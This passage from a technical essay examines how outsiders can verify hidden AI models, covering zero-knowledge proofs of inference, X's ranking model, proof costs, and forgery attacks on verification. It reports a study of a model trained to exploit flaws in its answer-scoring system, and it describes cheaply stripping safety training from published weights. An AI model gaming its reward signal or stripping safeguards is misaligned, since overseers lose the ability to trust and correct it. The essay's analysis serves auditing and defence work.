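*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic that supports the argument. The researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with the weights and the training data succeeded, and the team that could only query the model failed. The experiment involved only one model and four teams, and the three teams succeeded partly because they had the training data.

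*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that at most 16 steps of further training undid developers' attempts to make language models forget dangerous knowledge. The researchers could not have shown this with query access alone.

### What publication gives to attackers

Anyone who downloads such a model can take the same 16 steps. In *BadLlama* (2023), Gade, Lermen and colleagues removed the safety training from a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for less than $200 while keeping its general abilities. A provider can't take back weights that people have copied, so it can't cut off an abusive user the way it could block a customer of a hosted model.

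Published weights also let attackers practise without limit on their own copy of the model, which is the danger Buterin described. The provider sees only the attack that works. Rivals can also use the published weights.

How much each of these matters depends on the model. A thief gains nothing by retraining a fraud filter, because the shop still uses the original. The danger is that the thief can practise on a copy without limit. For a language model, retraining is probably worse, because someone with a copy whose safeguards have been removed doesn't need a jailbreak. Publishing a model trained on people's private behaviour can also harm people who are neither attackers nor customers.

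### Twitter, X and the ranking model

Since 2023, the social network X, formerly Twitter, has published much of its ranking system while keeping the trained model secret, as if the weights were a key. Its "For You" feed uses that model to choose and order posts for each user. When Twitter first published code for the feed, on 31 March 2023, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* pointed out that the code doesn't directly specify the ranking, which models learn from users' past behaviour. Twitter released neither the models nor the data. The code did reveal some scoring rules. CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* (2023) notes that paying subscribers could get double the score among people who didn't follow them and quadruple among those who did.

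Two and a half weeks later, Daniel Kang, Edward Gan and colleagues (2023) proposed a way to check the feed without the weights, in *Empowering Users to Verify Twitter's Algorithmic Integrity with zkml*. Twitter would commit to its ranking model and give users proofs of the scores. A user who suspected that Twitter was suppressing a post could ask for proofs for that post and the ones in the feed, then compare the scores. If the missing post scored higher, something other than the ranking model had kept it out.

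The group didn't have Twitter's weights, so it used another trained model in the demonstration. Checking a proof took 8.4 milliseconds on a laptop, but producing one took much longer. In September 2023, Kang wrote that verifying the Twitter model took six hours, which presumably includes producing the proof.

Kang told Weiss (2023), in *These researchers are terrified of A.I*, that Twitter had good reasons to keep the weights secret, because they were a trade secret and contained a lot of private data. He added that proofs would let auditors tell with certainty that Twitter "did the right thing". That goes too far, because the proofs would cover only the ranking model, while other parts of the system pick the posts it scores and filter the results. The proofs would also still pass if the model had learned to favour one party's posts.

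X's later releases have covered more of the system. In January 2026 it published the code of a new version, in which a model related to its language model Grok predicts how each user will react to each post. Musk promised a new release every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). But X left out how much each kind of reaction counts, which it had disclosed in 2023, "for security reasons". In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), Ruggero Lazzaroni, who simulates social networks at the University of Graz, said he had the code but not the model needed to run it.

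In May, X (2026) added a small trained version of the ranking model, called Phoenix, with two layers. Outsiders could now run the whole process, though not with the model that ranks the real feed. (An attacker also got a substitute to practise on.)

The largest release came on 13 August. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, describes production code for training and running Phoenix, the filters that limit a post's visibility, and the actual coefficients for each reaction. X multiplies each coefficient by the predicted probability of the reaction and adds up the results. A like counts 0.5, a reply 5, a copied link 20 and a report −234. Suppose Phoenix gives a user a 10% chance of liking a post, 1% of replying, 0.1% of copying the link and 0.005% of reporting it. Counting only these four reactions, the score is

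0.5 × 0.1 + 5 × 0.01 + 20 × 0.001 − 234 × 0.00005 ≈ 0.108.

Outsiders now know the coefficients, but they need the trained weights to calculate the probabilities for a real post. Those weights seem to have stayed secret. Only *What's missing* (2026), an anonymous guide to the code, states this directly, but its claim fits Antipov's report that X supplied synthetic data and reduced configurations for experiments.

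Bias could also be hardest to see in the probabilities. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* argues that X's political preferences have moved out of the code and into the trained model, which has learned that posts that provoke outrage get reactions. Reading the code can't confirm or refute that, but an experiment can at least measure the feed's effect on users. Nature Asia's *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026) summarises a study of nearly 5,000 users, which suggests that switching on the "For You" feed can shift political opinions in a conservative direction, and that the shift can persist after people return to a chronological feed. The study is evidence that outsiders can learn more than a little without the weights. But an auditor would need to look inside the model to find out whether the shift came from the training data, the coefficients or a deliberate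 adjustment.

X said it wanted to let people judge for themselves whether a platform was limiting their reach, according to Social Media Today. Commenters on Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* objected that nobody outside the company can tell whether X runs the code it published. Musk had promised in July to invite outside reviewers to check this, according to Rudra (2026), but there is no sign yet that they have.

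### Confidential audits and delayed publication

A provider can give auditors access to the weights without publishing them. Casper and colleagues suggest an interface that runs an auditor's tests on the provider's own machines, secure rooms at the provider's offices, and confidentiality agreements. In a similar plan, Twitter and OpenMined agreed to test tools for studying a model without seeing it or its data, according to OpenMined's *Announcing our partnership with Twitter to advance algorithmic transparency*.

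An audit covers only the model the auditor saw. Musk's reviewers could confirm what X was running on the day they came, but X could change it the next day. Proofs tied to a published commitment would show users that the audited model is still in use, which Kang and colleagues also had in mind. The public would still have to trust the auditor, whom the provider may well choose and pay.

Buterin's compromise would let everyone look, but later:

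1. The ranking service publishes a commitment to its model now, and proves that this model produced its rankings.
2. A year later, it publishes the weights and the random number used in the commitment.
3. Anyone can recompute the commitment. If it doesn't match, the service has published a different model.
4. Researchers can then study the model that ranked last year's posts.

ForkLog reports a version for X in which the company would publish its full code after one to two years. Buterin also wants all posts, likes and reposts recorded on a blockchain, so that X can't later alter them or their timestamps.

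People willing to wait a year for the weights may not need the proofs. The service could sign each ranking, and users could keep it with the inputs. Once the weights were public, anyone could repeat the computation, apart from small rounding differences. This would cost the service almost nothing. But proofs would expose a swapped model immediately, and they would work even when the inputs include other users' private data, which shouldn't be published.

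The delay doesn't solve the privacy problem, because personal data in the weights is still personal a year later. A service could perhaps commit separately to the part of the model that describes individual users and never publish that part, though researchers would then be studying an incomplete model. People would also discover faults late, so if a ranking model favoured one candidate, voters would find out after the election.

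For a payment filter, the value of the delay depends on how much the model changes in a year. If the provider only adjusts last year's weights a little, the published version closely resembles the current one, and a thief can practise on it. Retraining from scratch on new kinds of fraud makes the old weights less useful to the thief, but merchants also learn less from them about the filter now applied to their customers.

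## What proofs cost and how far the proved model differs from the served one

Buterin's first objection to proving a hidden model's answers, raised in 2024, was the amount of computing it takes. That year, zkLLM needed 803 seconds to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model had processed 2,048 tokens. An ordinary run of that size takes about 5 × 10¹³ operations, or roughly 0.2 to 0.4 seconds on the same GPU, so the proof took some 2,000 to 4,000 times as long. As of late 2026, the best systems take less than 100 times as long as an ordinary run. In most of them, the proved model also gives slightly different answers from the model that customers would otherwise get, and faster hardware won't remove that difference.

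### Where the computing goes

Xia and colleagues trace the overhead to four sources. The first is field arithmetic. AI chips have special units for multiplying matrices of 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, but field elements are 31 to 256 bits wide. Multiplying two 256-bit numbers in 32-bit pieces takes 64 small multiplications by the schoolbook method, and the prover must then compute the remainder. Until very recently, provers didn't use the chips' matrix units.

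The second is the record of intermediate values. A prover must account for every number a layer produces, whereas a computer running the model normally can discard most of them once the next layer has used them. When Solberg used Sable to prove 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, the record contained about 83 billion numbers, or about 20 million per token.

The prover then has to encode and hash these numbers to commit to them. Xia and colleagues cite a measurement in which committing to 268 million numbers and proving one claim about them took 463 seconds on a high-end server CPU. At that rate, Sable's record would take about 40 hours, but on a GPU the whole proof takes a minute and a half.

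Memory is the fourth source. Sable commits to 117 billion numbers, including the weights. At four bytes each, they fill about 470 gigabytes, but the GPU has only 96. Solberg's prover therefore works through the model layer by layer and recalculates values when it needs them again. It still ran out of memory in two trials, one with eight sequences of 4,096 tokens and the other with a single sequence of 32,000.

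Part of the proving work is the same however short the text is. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) measured proving times for two sizes of GPT-2 and found that going from 4 tokens to 32 multiplied them by only about 1.8, while storing the weights with fewer bits made much less difference. Short requests therefore take more work per token when proved one at a time, and provers save work by batching them. Sable proves four sequences of 4,096 tokens together in 2.74 times the time it needs for one. A single sequence of 16,384 tokens takes 1.57 times as long as those four, because attention relates each token to every earlier one.

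### The figures of late 2026

The zkLLM and DeepProve figures below come from Xia and colleagues, except for the estimate of zkLLM's overhead. DeepProve proves whole generated replies of small language models. Solberg gives the times for FlashProve and Sable, and Song gives FlashProve's overhead and the figures for FlashProve-Next.

| System | Model | Tokens | Hardware | Proving time | Proof size | Overhead | Weights hidden? |
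|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 2,048 | One A100 | 803 s | Under 0.2 MB | About 2,000–4,000 times (estimate) | Yes |
| DeepProve | GPT-2, 124 million | Whole replies | CPU server | 60 s per 174 tokens at best | No figure | No figure | Described as zero-knowledge |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | 24 requests of 1,024 | One H100 | 223 s for all 24 | 19 MB per request | 71–93 times reading the prompt | Yes |
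| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 | One RTX PRO 6000 | 92.5 s | 141 MB | 50 times serving | No |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 16,384 | One RTX PRO 6000 | 398 s | 362 MB | 41 times serving | No |
| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3-0.6B, 0.6 billion | No figure | One RTX 6000D | 450 s for 153 samples | 8 MB | No figure | Yes |

The proofs establish different things. By default, a FlashProve proof covers a single token. A Sable proof covers every token of a reply, the random choices behind them and the rule for when to stop, but it does not hide the weights. FlashProve-Next checks only a sample of the computation. The times exclude the one-time commitment to the weights, which took zkLLM 986 seconds.

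To compare speeds, Solberg divides the proving time by the number of parameters and the number of tokens. That gives 30.2 picoseconds for zkLLM, 0.56 for FlashProve (counting only the parameters that each token uses) and 0.48 to 0.75 for Sable on Qwen2.5-32B. FlashProve is about 54 times faster than zkLLM on this measure, and both hide the weights. Some of that gain comes from newer hardware, since an H100 is much faster than an A100. The measure also depends on the model. Sable's figure rises to between 3.4 and 6.3 for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model.

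The overheads also have different baselines. Sable's factor of 41 to 50 is relative to Solberg's own serving software. Ordinary software that serves the same model with 8-bit numbers reads a prompt faster, so relative to that software the factor is about 90, about the same as FlashProve's.

The overhead depends even more on how busy the server is. Suppose a customer sends a prompt of 4,096 tokens and gets 512 back. At Sable's speed, the proof would take around 104 seconds. A GPU that serves only this customer generates one token at a time and spends about 21 seconds on the reply, so the proof takes 5 times as long. If the GPU serves 32 such customers together, it spends the equivalent of 1.4 seconds on each, and the same proof takes about 75 times as long. Pogorelec likewise reports that FlashProve's overhead was highest at the heaviest load tested. Commercial providers keep their servers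 busy, so the higher factors are the realistic ones for them.

The start-up Attestable reports 53 tokens per second for a 31-billion-parameter model on one H100. This is close to Sable, whose 4,096-token proof is equivalent to 44 tokens per second. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that Attestable labels its benchmarks alpha results and its system also converts matrix multiplications to integers.

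### What the integer version gets wrong

Converting a model to integers can change its answer. Suppose the thief from the first example spends €249.80, with the other two inputs unchanged. The payment filter's score is 4.996 + 3 + 4 − 12 = −0.004, so the payment goes through. An integer version that stores inputs in hundredths rounds 2.498 to 2.50, gets a score of exactly 0 and blocks the payment. A provider that runs the original filter but proves the integer version can't prove this approval, even though it ran the filter honestly.

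Such near-ties are common in language models. Solberg ran Sable's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B and the 16-bit original over a standard set of Wikipedia articles, and their top predictions for the next token differed at 13.7% of positions. Some difference is normal when a provider compresses a model, but two common 8-bit formats differed from the original at only 4.5% and 6.1% of positions. FlashProve's integer version of Maverick differs from the 16-bit model at 6.8% of positions on one set of texts and 9.4% on another. Some of that difference may not come from the proof system, because FlashProve starts from weights that someone else had already compressed to 4 bits.

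These rates are for single tokens after identical text, so whole replies differ more often. If differences were independent from token to token and as common as in the Wikipedia test, about 5% of 20-token replies from Sable's two versions would match word for word. The real share is probably higher, because a model predicts its own text more easily than Wikipedia's.

A different word is often just as good, though. Solberg also tested the models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems:

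| Model | MMLU, original | MMLU, integer | GSM8K, original | GSM8K, integer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 83.2% | 81.8% | 88.6% | 88.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.8% | 80.4% | 93.9% | 92.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 79.6% | 78.0% | 92.7% | 91.4% |

Most customers would accept losses of this size. (According to Solberg, FlashProve's developers ran no such tests.) But average scores can hide a change in behaviour. On the mathematics problems, the original Qwen3-32B opened 92 of 1,319 answers in a chatty step-by-step style, and the integer version opened 527 that way. If rounding can change the style this much, safety tests on the original model may not fully apply to the integer version, so an auditor should test the version the provider commits to.

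More precise integers would narrow the gap but increase proving time. Sable stores some numbers in the attention step with 8 bits. Using 12 bits would remove 37% of the gap for Qwen2.5-32B, as measured by how well the model predicts text. Solberg estimates that it would multiply proving time by 1.3 for 4,096 tokens and by 1.68 for 16,384.

To remove the mismatch, Solberg proposes that the provider serve the integer version to everyone. Customers would get a slightly worse model, but the proof would cover exactly what they received. He wrote software that serves this version. For a single user, it generates tokens slightly faster than the ordinary 8-bit version. With 32 users, it generates them at 79% of the ordinary speed and takes 2.7 times as long to process their prompts.

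Song objects to the other option, in which the provider serves the original model and proves the integer version where the two agree. An honest provider will sometimes fail to produce a proof, and the customer can learn something about the model's hidden numbers from each failure. With the payment filter, a missing proof would show that the score was very close to zero, so the weights very nearly satisfy a particular equation. Song shows that if failures depend on the hidden numbers at all, enough queries will expose a difference between models that the proofs are supposed to hide.

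An integer version can also fail to give an answer for some inputs, because Sable leaves the result undefined if certain numbers grow too large. Solberg found no such input in 3.45 million tokens of ordinary text or in 160 sequences built to trigger the problem. He adds that someone with the weights might still find one, which would give the server an excuse to refuse that input.

### Checking samples of the real computation

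FlashProve-Next avoids the integer version. The provider commits to the weights in the format it actually uses and runs its normal floating-point software, which records the inputs and outputs of each block of computation. The prover then picks blocks at random, recomputes each one from its recorded inputs inside the proof, and checks that the recorded output is within the operation's allowed rounding error. Because every check starts from recorded inputs, rounding errors cannot build up across blocks.

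The target is for an honest provider to fail to produce a proof for at most about one response in a million. In Song's tests on five models, none of about 3.8 million honest checks failed, but that is too few checks to confirm that the target is met. The failure rate could still be nearly one in a million per check, and with 315 checks per response, about one response in 4,000 would then fail. Meeting the target therefore depends on Song's rounding bounds holding for the software that the provider runs.

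If a provider skips a share s of the computation and the prover has to check k random pieces, the chance of catching it is

1 − (1 − s)ᵏ.

Song's default is 105 samples from each of three pools. A provider that skips 10% of the work in one pool is caught with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰⁵, or about 99.998%.

Yet Song's default guarantee covers only providers that cheat on at least half of the computation or half of the tokens. The provider chooses the sample by hashing its own records, so it can retry in private until the sample misses every skipped piece. If the chance of a miss is about 1 in 64,000, the provider needs around 64,000 tries, which a computer can run quickly. For a provider that skips half, the chance is 2⁻¹⁰⁵, and even 2⁶⁴ tries would almost certainly fail. If an outsider supplies the randomness after the provider has committed to its records, retrying is much harder, and Song uses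 153 samples in all.

The default thresholds let a provider skip just under half of the work in a pool, or replace just under half of the tokens, in every response. Song argues that they are still strict enough to catch the usual ways of saving money. Serving a smaller model makes every block wrong, and compressing all the matrix products made 68% of the blocks wrong in one measurement, or all of them under the system's stricter accounting. But a provider that does all the work and then changes "approve" to "block" in a 40-word reply stays far below the threshold, and Song explicitly excludes such tampering from the guarantee.

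A provider can also skip some computation without the sampling detecting it by dropping the tokens that attention weighs least, because this changes the result by less than the permitted rounding error. If it knew exactly which tokens to drop, it could skip 12–15% of the computation on texts of 4,000 tokens and 34–55% on texts of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens. Recording one more number for each attention step reduces these shares to 6–8% and 19–37%.

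The provider can publish stricter thresholds, but lowering them to 10% takes 2,073 samples instead of 315 and about 6.6 times as much proving. FlashProve-Next's design is promising, but its prover is still slow, taking 450 seconds for the small Qwen3-0.6B with only 153 samples.

### What providers can afford to prove

Proving every answer is still impractical for a mass-market chatbot. To prove everything that one eight-GPU server reads, a provider using FlashProve would need roughly 570 to 740 more GPUs. Buterin's objection holds there, but it is much weaker where answers are few or valuable. Solberg estimates that, with the GPU rented at $2.50 an hour, a 4,096-token Sable proof costs 6.4 cents and a 16,384-token proof costs 28 cents. A bank could easily pay that for each loan decision, although Sable would not keep its weights secret and the bank would have to store a large file. FlashProve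 takes about 9 seconds of GPU time per 1,024-token request, which would cost less than a cent at the same rental price. A payment filter can be far smaller than any of these models, so its provider could probably prove every refusal, and could produce the proof after the customer has left the shop.

Auditing a random sample of answers is practical even for very large models. With FlashProve, 500 proofs take about 77 minutes on one H100, and the auditor never needs the weights. The provider has to commit to its answers before the auditor chooses which ones to check. Otherwise, it could run the proper model only for the answers being checked.

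Such an audit can detect less if the provider serves the original model instead of the integer version. If the provider serves the original and 9% of honest tokens fail to match, an auditor should expect about 45 mismatches in 500, give or take 6. Using a cheaper model for 1% of requests would add at most 5, which the auditor couldn't tell from chance. If the provider serves the integer version, a single mismatch proves a fault. In that case, 500 checks would have about a 92% chance of exposing the same 1% substitution if the cheaper model picks a different token half the time, and about a 99% chance if it always does.

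Proving only disputed answers takes the least computing. Even zkLLM's 13 minutes would have been acceptable for a court case. The provider must have published its commitment beforehand and must keep the old weights, and the customer needs a signed copy of the answer. But customers who suspect nothing won't ask for a proof, so disputes alone would not expose a provider that quietly serves everyone a slightly cheaper model.

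## What a valid proof of inference leaves open

A valid proof of inference shows that some weights match the published commitment and turn the input into the answer in a network of the published shape. It doesn't show whether those weights are any good, whether anyone has tested them, or how much computing went into the answer. Popular accounts are often unclear about these limits. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) cites a glossary by Ledger, a maker of cryptocurrency wallets, which says that such a proof includes the model's size and confirms "that a certain computation has been done".

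How much this matters depends on whom the customer distrusts. In an example from Anthropic, a service that routes requests to other companies' models secretly substitutes a cheaper model. A customer who trusts the developer can get the commitment from the developer, and the routing service then can't produce a valid proof for the cheaper model's answer. If the customer distrusts the developer, the commitment is much weaker evidence, because the developer chose the weights behind it.

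### A small model behind a large one

In July 2026, Gong and colleagues showed how a provider could exploit that choice. The provider declares a large network, commits to weights for it, and then answers customers by running a much smaller model, yet all its proofs are still valid.

This is possible because a proof establishes that an equation holds, however the prover arrived at it. Someone who states that the whole numbers from 1 to 100 add up to 5,050 is right whether they did 99 additions or multiplied 50 by 101. A provider can create a similar shortcut by choosing a large network's weights so that a small model always produces the same answers. Because the weights are secret, nobody else notices the shortcut. A provider that skips the computation and does it properly later normally saves no work, but this assumes that no such shortcut exists.

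Gong and colleagues tested this with the proof procedure of zkGPT. They ran a transformer with 6 layers and a width of 512, but declared one with 12 layers and a width of 1,024. A model that really had the declared size took 2.4 times as long to process a prompt and 3.1 times as long to generate text. Both proofs were 88.3 kilobytes and took about the same time to produce and check. The test models were tiny, but the argument is algebraic and doesn't depend on their size.

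The provider saves computing only when it answers customers, because it still has to prove the computation of the large declared network. Suppose running the declared model takes 3 units of computing per answer, running the small one takes 1, and a proof takes 70 times as much as running the declared model, or 210 units. A provider that proves every answer uses 211 units per answer instead of 213, a saving of less than 1%. If it proves only one answer in a thousand, it uses 1.21 units per answer on average instead of 3.21, a saving of 62%. The trick therefore saves a large share of the computing mainly under occasional audits, which are also the only arrangement most providers of large models could afford.

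The conference reviewers who accepted the paper doubted that providers would have much reason to overstate a model's size. They wrote that customers often judge a model by its answers rather than its size, that a large gap between the declared and real models might be noticeable, and that a small gap would save little. Gong and colleagues argue that even small savings add up for a provider with many customers. The reviewers' objection seems right for a merchant who buys a fraud filter, since a small filter that catches fraud is as good as a large one. It is weaker where a price or quota depends on the number of parameters. A company trying to evade limits on AI development would want its model to look smaller than it is, and this result wouldn't help with that.

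### Why the proof system is still sound

Soundness rules out proofs of false statements, but here the statement is true. Weights matching the commitment exist, and the declared network with those weights gives that answer. The relation the provider proves has no condition on how much work the provider does, so a provider that does less work still satisfies it. Gong and colleagues make the same point and locate the error in what people infer from the proof.

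The provider is free to choose only the weights, so taking away that choice removes the problem. If the weights are public, anyone can examine them or run the model to find out what they are paying for. A reference hash also works. For example, a customer who orders the open model Qwen2.5-32B through Solberg's system can compute the expected commitment from the published weight file, and a provider with other weights would have a different one. Gong and colleagues therefore exclude both public weights and reference hashes from their attack. For a secret model, someone who has seen the weights has to supply the reference, such as an auditor who examines them and signs the commitment.

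Other remedies are weaker. A provider could prove facts about the structure of its weights, but Gong and colleagues expect that attackers could design around any particular test, and that proving that no shortcut exists would generally be very difficult. An enclave can attest to which program ran, if the customer trusts the hardware. Auditors could send unusually hard prompts, which makes cheating riskier but doesn't rule it out.

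### Proving test results for the same commitment

Most customers want to know how well a model works, and a provider can prove that directly. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, proposed that a provider prove its secret model's outputs on a public dataset and package the proofs into a certificate that the model reaches a stated accuracy or fairness score. (A zkSNARK is a short zero-knowledge proof that needs no conversation.) With test inputs x₁ to xₙ and correct answers y₁ to yₙ, the statement becomes:

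there exist W and r such that Com(W, r) = C and A(W, xᵢ) = yᵢ for at least k of the n inputs.

For the payment filter, a tiny test set might look like this:

| Amount, payments, shop index | Score | Decision | What the payment was |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 2 | 3 | block | fraud |
| 2, 5, 2 | 1 | block | fraud |
| 1, 1, 1 | −7 | approve | genuine |
| 6, 1, 0 | 1 | block | genuine |

The provider can prove that the filter is right on three of the four payments. It could also prove that the filter blocks one genuine payment in two. Proving this rate separately for different groups of cardholders would be a simple fairness test. The provider should prove only the totals, because the four raw scores would reveal the weights.

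The certificate and the proof attached to each later answer both contain the commitment C, so a merchant can confirm that the tested filter is the one in use by checking that the two strings match. If the provider replaces the filter after the test, the strings differ, and *AViD Workshop 2026* points out that the test results may then no longer hold. A provider that updates its model every day would have to prove the test again every day.

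That would be affordable for a language model. The MMLU exam has about 14,000 questions, and each answer is a single letter, so a FlashProve proof, which covers one token, is enough for each. At about 9 seconds of GPU time per question, the whole exam would take some 36 hours on one H100, or about $90 at $2.50 an hour, provided that each question fits into 1,024 tokens. The provider would pay this once per version of the model. Tests that require long replies would need a system that proves every token.

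Such a certificate also makes the declared size less important. If a provider has hidden a small model in a large network, the certified score is the small model's, and the customer can decide whether that performance is worth the price.

A provider can train its model on the questions in a public test, though auditors can reduce this problem by choosing questions after the provider has committed. The certificate also has to cover everything that shapes the answers, because a chatbot that passes a safety test may behave quite differently once the provider adds hidden instructions to every prompt. Song therefore includes the hidden prompts, the sampling rule and the number formats in FlashProve-Next's commitment, so changing any of them changes the commitment. Song's guarantee doesn't cover whether external tools return true information. It also doesn't cover text that other models contribute,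 such as summaries of the model's reasoning, unless the provider commits to those models separately.

### When the prover can predict the random numbers

Everything so far assumes that nobody can produce a valid proof of a false statement. Mathematicians prove this for each system under certain assumptions, and in 2025 one of these assumptions turned out to be less safe than most cryptographers had thought.

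In the Fiat–Shamir method, the provider replaces the verifier's random numbers with hashes of its own messages. The usual security proofs treat the hash function as truly random, so that anyone can learn an output only by querying the function, but a real hash function is a fixed public program. Cryptographers had long known of protocols that become insecure when a real hash function replaces the ideal one, but they had designed those protocols to fail.

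Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov showed in *How to Prove False Statements* (2025) that a cheating prover can also get a false output accepted by a standard proof system based on GKR, the method that chains sumchecks through the layers of a network. For any hash function, they construct a circuit that makes this possible. The circuit computes the hash function itself, so it can predict the supposedly random numbers that the proof depends on. For any circuit, they can also build another that gives the same output as the original on every input, but for which a cheating prover can "prove" any output. A verifier therefore has to know how a program's circuit is written, as well as what the program computes.

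One proposed repair is to ensure that the permitted circuits cannot compute the hash function, either by choosing a more complex function or by restricting the circuits. This conflicts with recursion, in which one proof establishes that the verifier would accept another. The verifier computes hashes, so the circuit for a recursive proof has to compute them too. Solberg has already built a circuit that computes Sable's hash function, as a step towards shorter proofs. Cryptographers have also proposed changes to the Fiat–Shamir method itself.

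The danger to proofs of inference seems limited for now. The attacker must design the circuit, but when a model's architecture is public, the customer knows the circuit, and an ordinary transformer does not need a hash function. A cheating provider would have to hide the hash computation in the weights, and nobody seems to have shown that this works for a real model. Systems that hide the architecture give the provider more opportunity to cheat, because the public circuit is then a general one that runs whatever model the provider has committed to. Designers of these systems therefore have more reason to adopt a repair.

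### Missing constraints and software errors

Developers' mistakes are probably a greater danger than flaws in the mathematics. A proof system checks only the conditions that its developers wrote down, and a missing condition can let an incorrect computation pass.

The earlier example rounded 1,924 ten-thousandths to 19 hundredths, with a remainder of 24. If the developers forgot to limit the size of the remainder, the provider could instead claim a result of 5 with a remainder of 1,424, because 5 × 100 + 1,424 is also 1,924. It could choose any result in this way at every rounding step in the network.

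Such mistakes are hard to notice because honest proofs pass with or without the missing condition, so developers have to test with forgeries. Song tried 14 kinds of cheating against FlashProve-Next's newer prover, and the verifier rejected all of them. But such tests cover only the forgeries somebody thought of. Solberg instead proves mathematically that each building block of Sable's constraint system has exactly one output that satisfies its conditions. In the rounding example, 19 would be the only possible result.

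Software can also carry out a correct design incorrectly. In the sumcheck on the payment filter, the provider has to hash its first polynomial, 11 − 45a + 26a², to get the merchant's random number. Suppose that the software leaves the polynomial out of the hash. The provider can then compute the random number before it chooses the polynomial. If the number is 3, it sends

11 − 51a + 28a².

The values of this polynomial at 0 and 1 add up to −1, the false score that lets the thief's payment through. At a = 3 it gives 110, the same value as the honest polynomial, so the provider can complete the remaining steps honestly and the merchant accepts the proof. In 2022 the security company Trail of Bits found this type of mistake, in which the hash omits a required input, in several real proof systems.

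An error in the verifier is the most serious, since everyone relies on its result. Errors in the GPU programs that run models or produce proofs threaten soundness less, but they may be common. *A Team of Researchers from Columbia and CertiK Introduce TensorLean* (Sutter, 2026) reports that a tool for checking such programs in Lean proved 83 of 149 correct and found 38 bugs. These programs were not part of a proof system, but a similar bug could break the rounding bounds that FlashProve-Next relies on and leave an honest provider unable to prove its answers.

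### What the Lean proofs cover

Machine-checked mathematics can rule out some of these errors. FlashProve and FlashProve-Next both come with proofs in Lean, but the two sets cover different things:

| | FlashProve | FlashProve-Next |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness | Proved in Lean for the protocol | Lean proofs of its round-by-round soundness and of several components, such as the sampling of tokens |
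| Zero knowledge | Proved in Lean for the protocol | Not among the listed Lean results; still open for the newer prover |
| Verifier | A slow one in Lean, and a fast one in C++ that developers test against it | Versions in Lean, and separate ones in Rust and Python |
| Prover | Tested only | Tested only |
| Rounding on GPUs | Not needed, because the model uses integers | Assumed, with measurements in support |

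The open question about zero knowledge matters to a provider with secret weights. Cryptographers prove zero knowledge by describing a *simulator*, a program that produces convincing proofs without access to the secret. If proofs made without the weights look the same as real ones, the real ones can't reveal anything about the weights. The newer prover, which produced the 8-megabyte proofs of Qwen3-0.6B, masks the weights, but Song has not yet completed this argument to show that the masking is sufficient.

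Lean proves only that theorems follow from their definitions and assumptions. It can't prove that a real hash function behaves like an ideal random one, so even a flawless Lean proof that relies on this assumption gives no protection against the kind of attack that Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov found.

The definitions can also be wrong. Sonny's *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not* presents seven small files that Lean accepts. Five of them appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and one calls the number 1 prime. Automated checks catch three of the six tricks, for example by listing every assumption a proof uses. The other three depend on misleading definitions, which only a person reading them will notice. Song reports that FlashProve-Next's 28 Lean files contain no unfinished proofs and use only standard assumptions, which rules out some of the tricks that automated checks can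 catch.

In a proof system, a bad definition could be easy to miss. For example, someone could prove in Lean that a verifier accepts an answer only if some set of weights produces it, and forget to require that those weights match the commitment. The theorem would be correct, but the system would let a provider pick new weights for every customer.

People may soon spend most of their effort reading the definitions. In *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, Dalal describes how the AI model Claude wrote Lean proofs of the main theorems behind VEIL, a tool that adds zero knowledge to proof systems built on hash functions. The theorems rest on thirty pages of new arguments. Dalal, who also worked on FlashProve, considers the Lean proofs strong evidence that the theorems follow from their stated assumptions, but no substitute for thorough review by other cryptographers. VEIL adds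 only about 3% to the prover's work, so if its assumptions hold, hiding the weights need not make proofs much slower.

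## Whether sound training can be proved

A proof of inference takes the committed weights as given. Under Buterin's proposal, the makers of a hidden model would also have to prove that they had trained it reasonably. Reasonable training could mean that the declared procedure ran on the data they committed to, that the data were fit to learn from, or that the finished model behaves well. Each can be true without the others. If an employee slips false records into the training file, the procedure may still run exactly as declared. A provider that steals a good model can truthfully prove its high scores without having trained anything.

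### Keeping a record of the run

Repeating a whole training run to check it takes as much computing as the original. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed repeating only parts of it. The trainer saves the weights at regular intervals and records which examples were used at each step. A checker loads one saved set of weights, repeats the training up to the next, and compares the result with the weights saved there. Rounding differs between machines, so the checker accepts any result within a preset distance of the saved weights. To limit the work, the checker repeats mainly the steps where the weights changed most.

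The researchers wanted to settle disputes over who had trained a stolen model, and to check on outside workers who do part of the training. They argued that forging a training record would take at least as much computing as honest training. By 2022, others had used less computing than that to forge records that passed the check.

Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *On the Fundamental Limits of Formally (Dis)Proving Robustness in Proof-of-Learning*, added two attacks that exploit the tolerance for rounding and the steps that nobody repeats. The team included all seven of the original researchers. They also explained that nobody can currently prove such a scheme secure, because it is an open question whether someone who knows the final weights can find another path to them more easily than by training. They concluded that formal guarantees will probably need more cryptography. A later version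 of the paper is titled *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*.

Even without forgeries, the checker needs the weights and the training data, so the method suits a trusted auditor and not the public.

### Proving a step and chaining the steps

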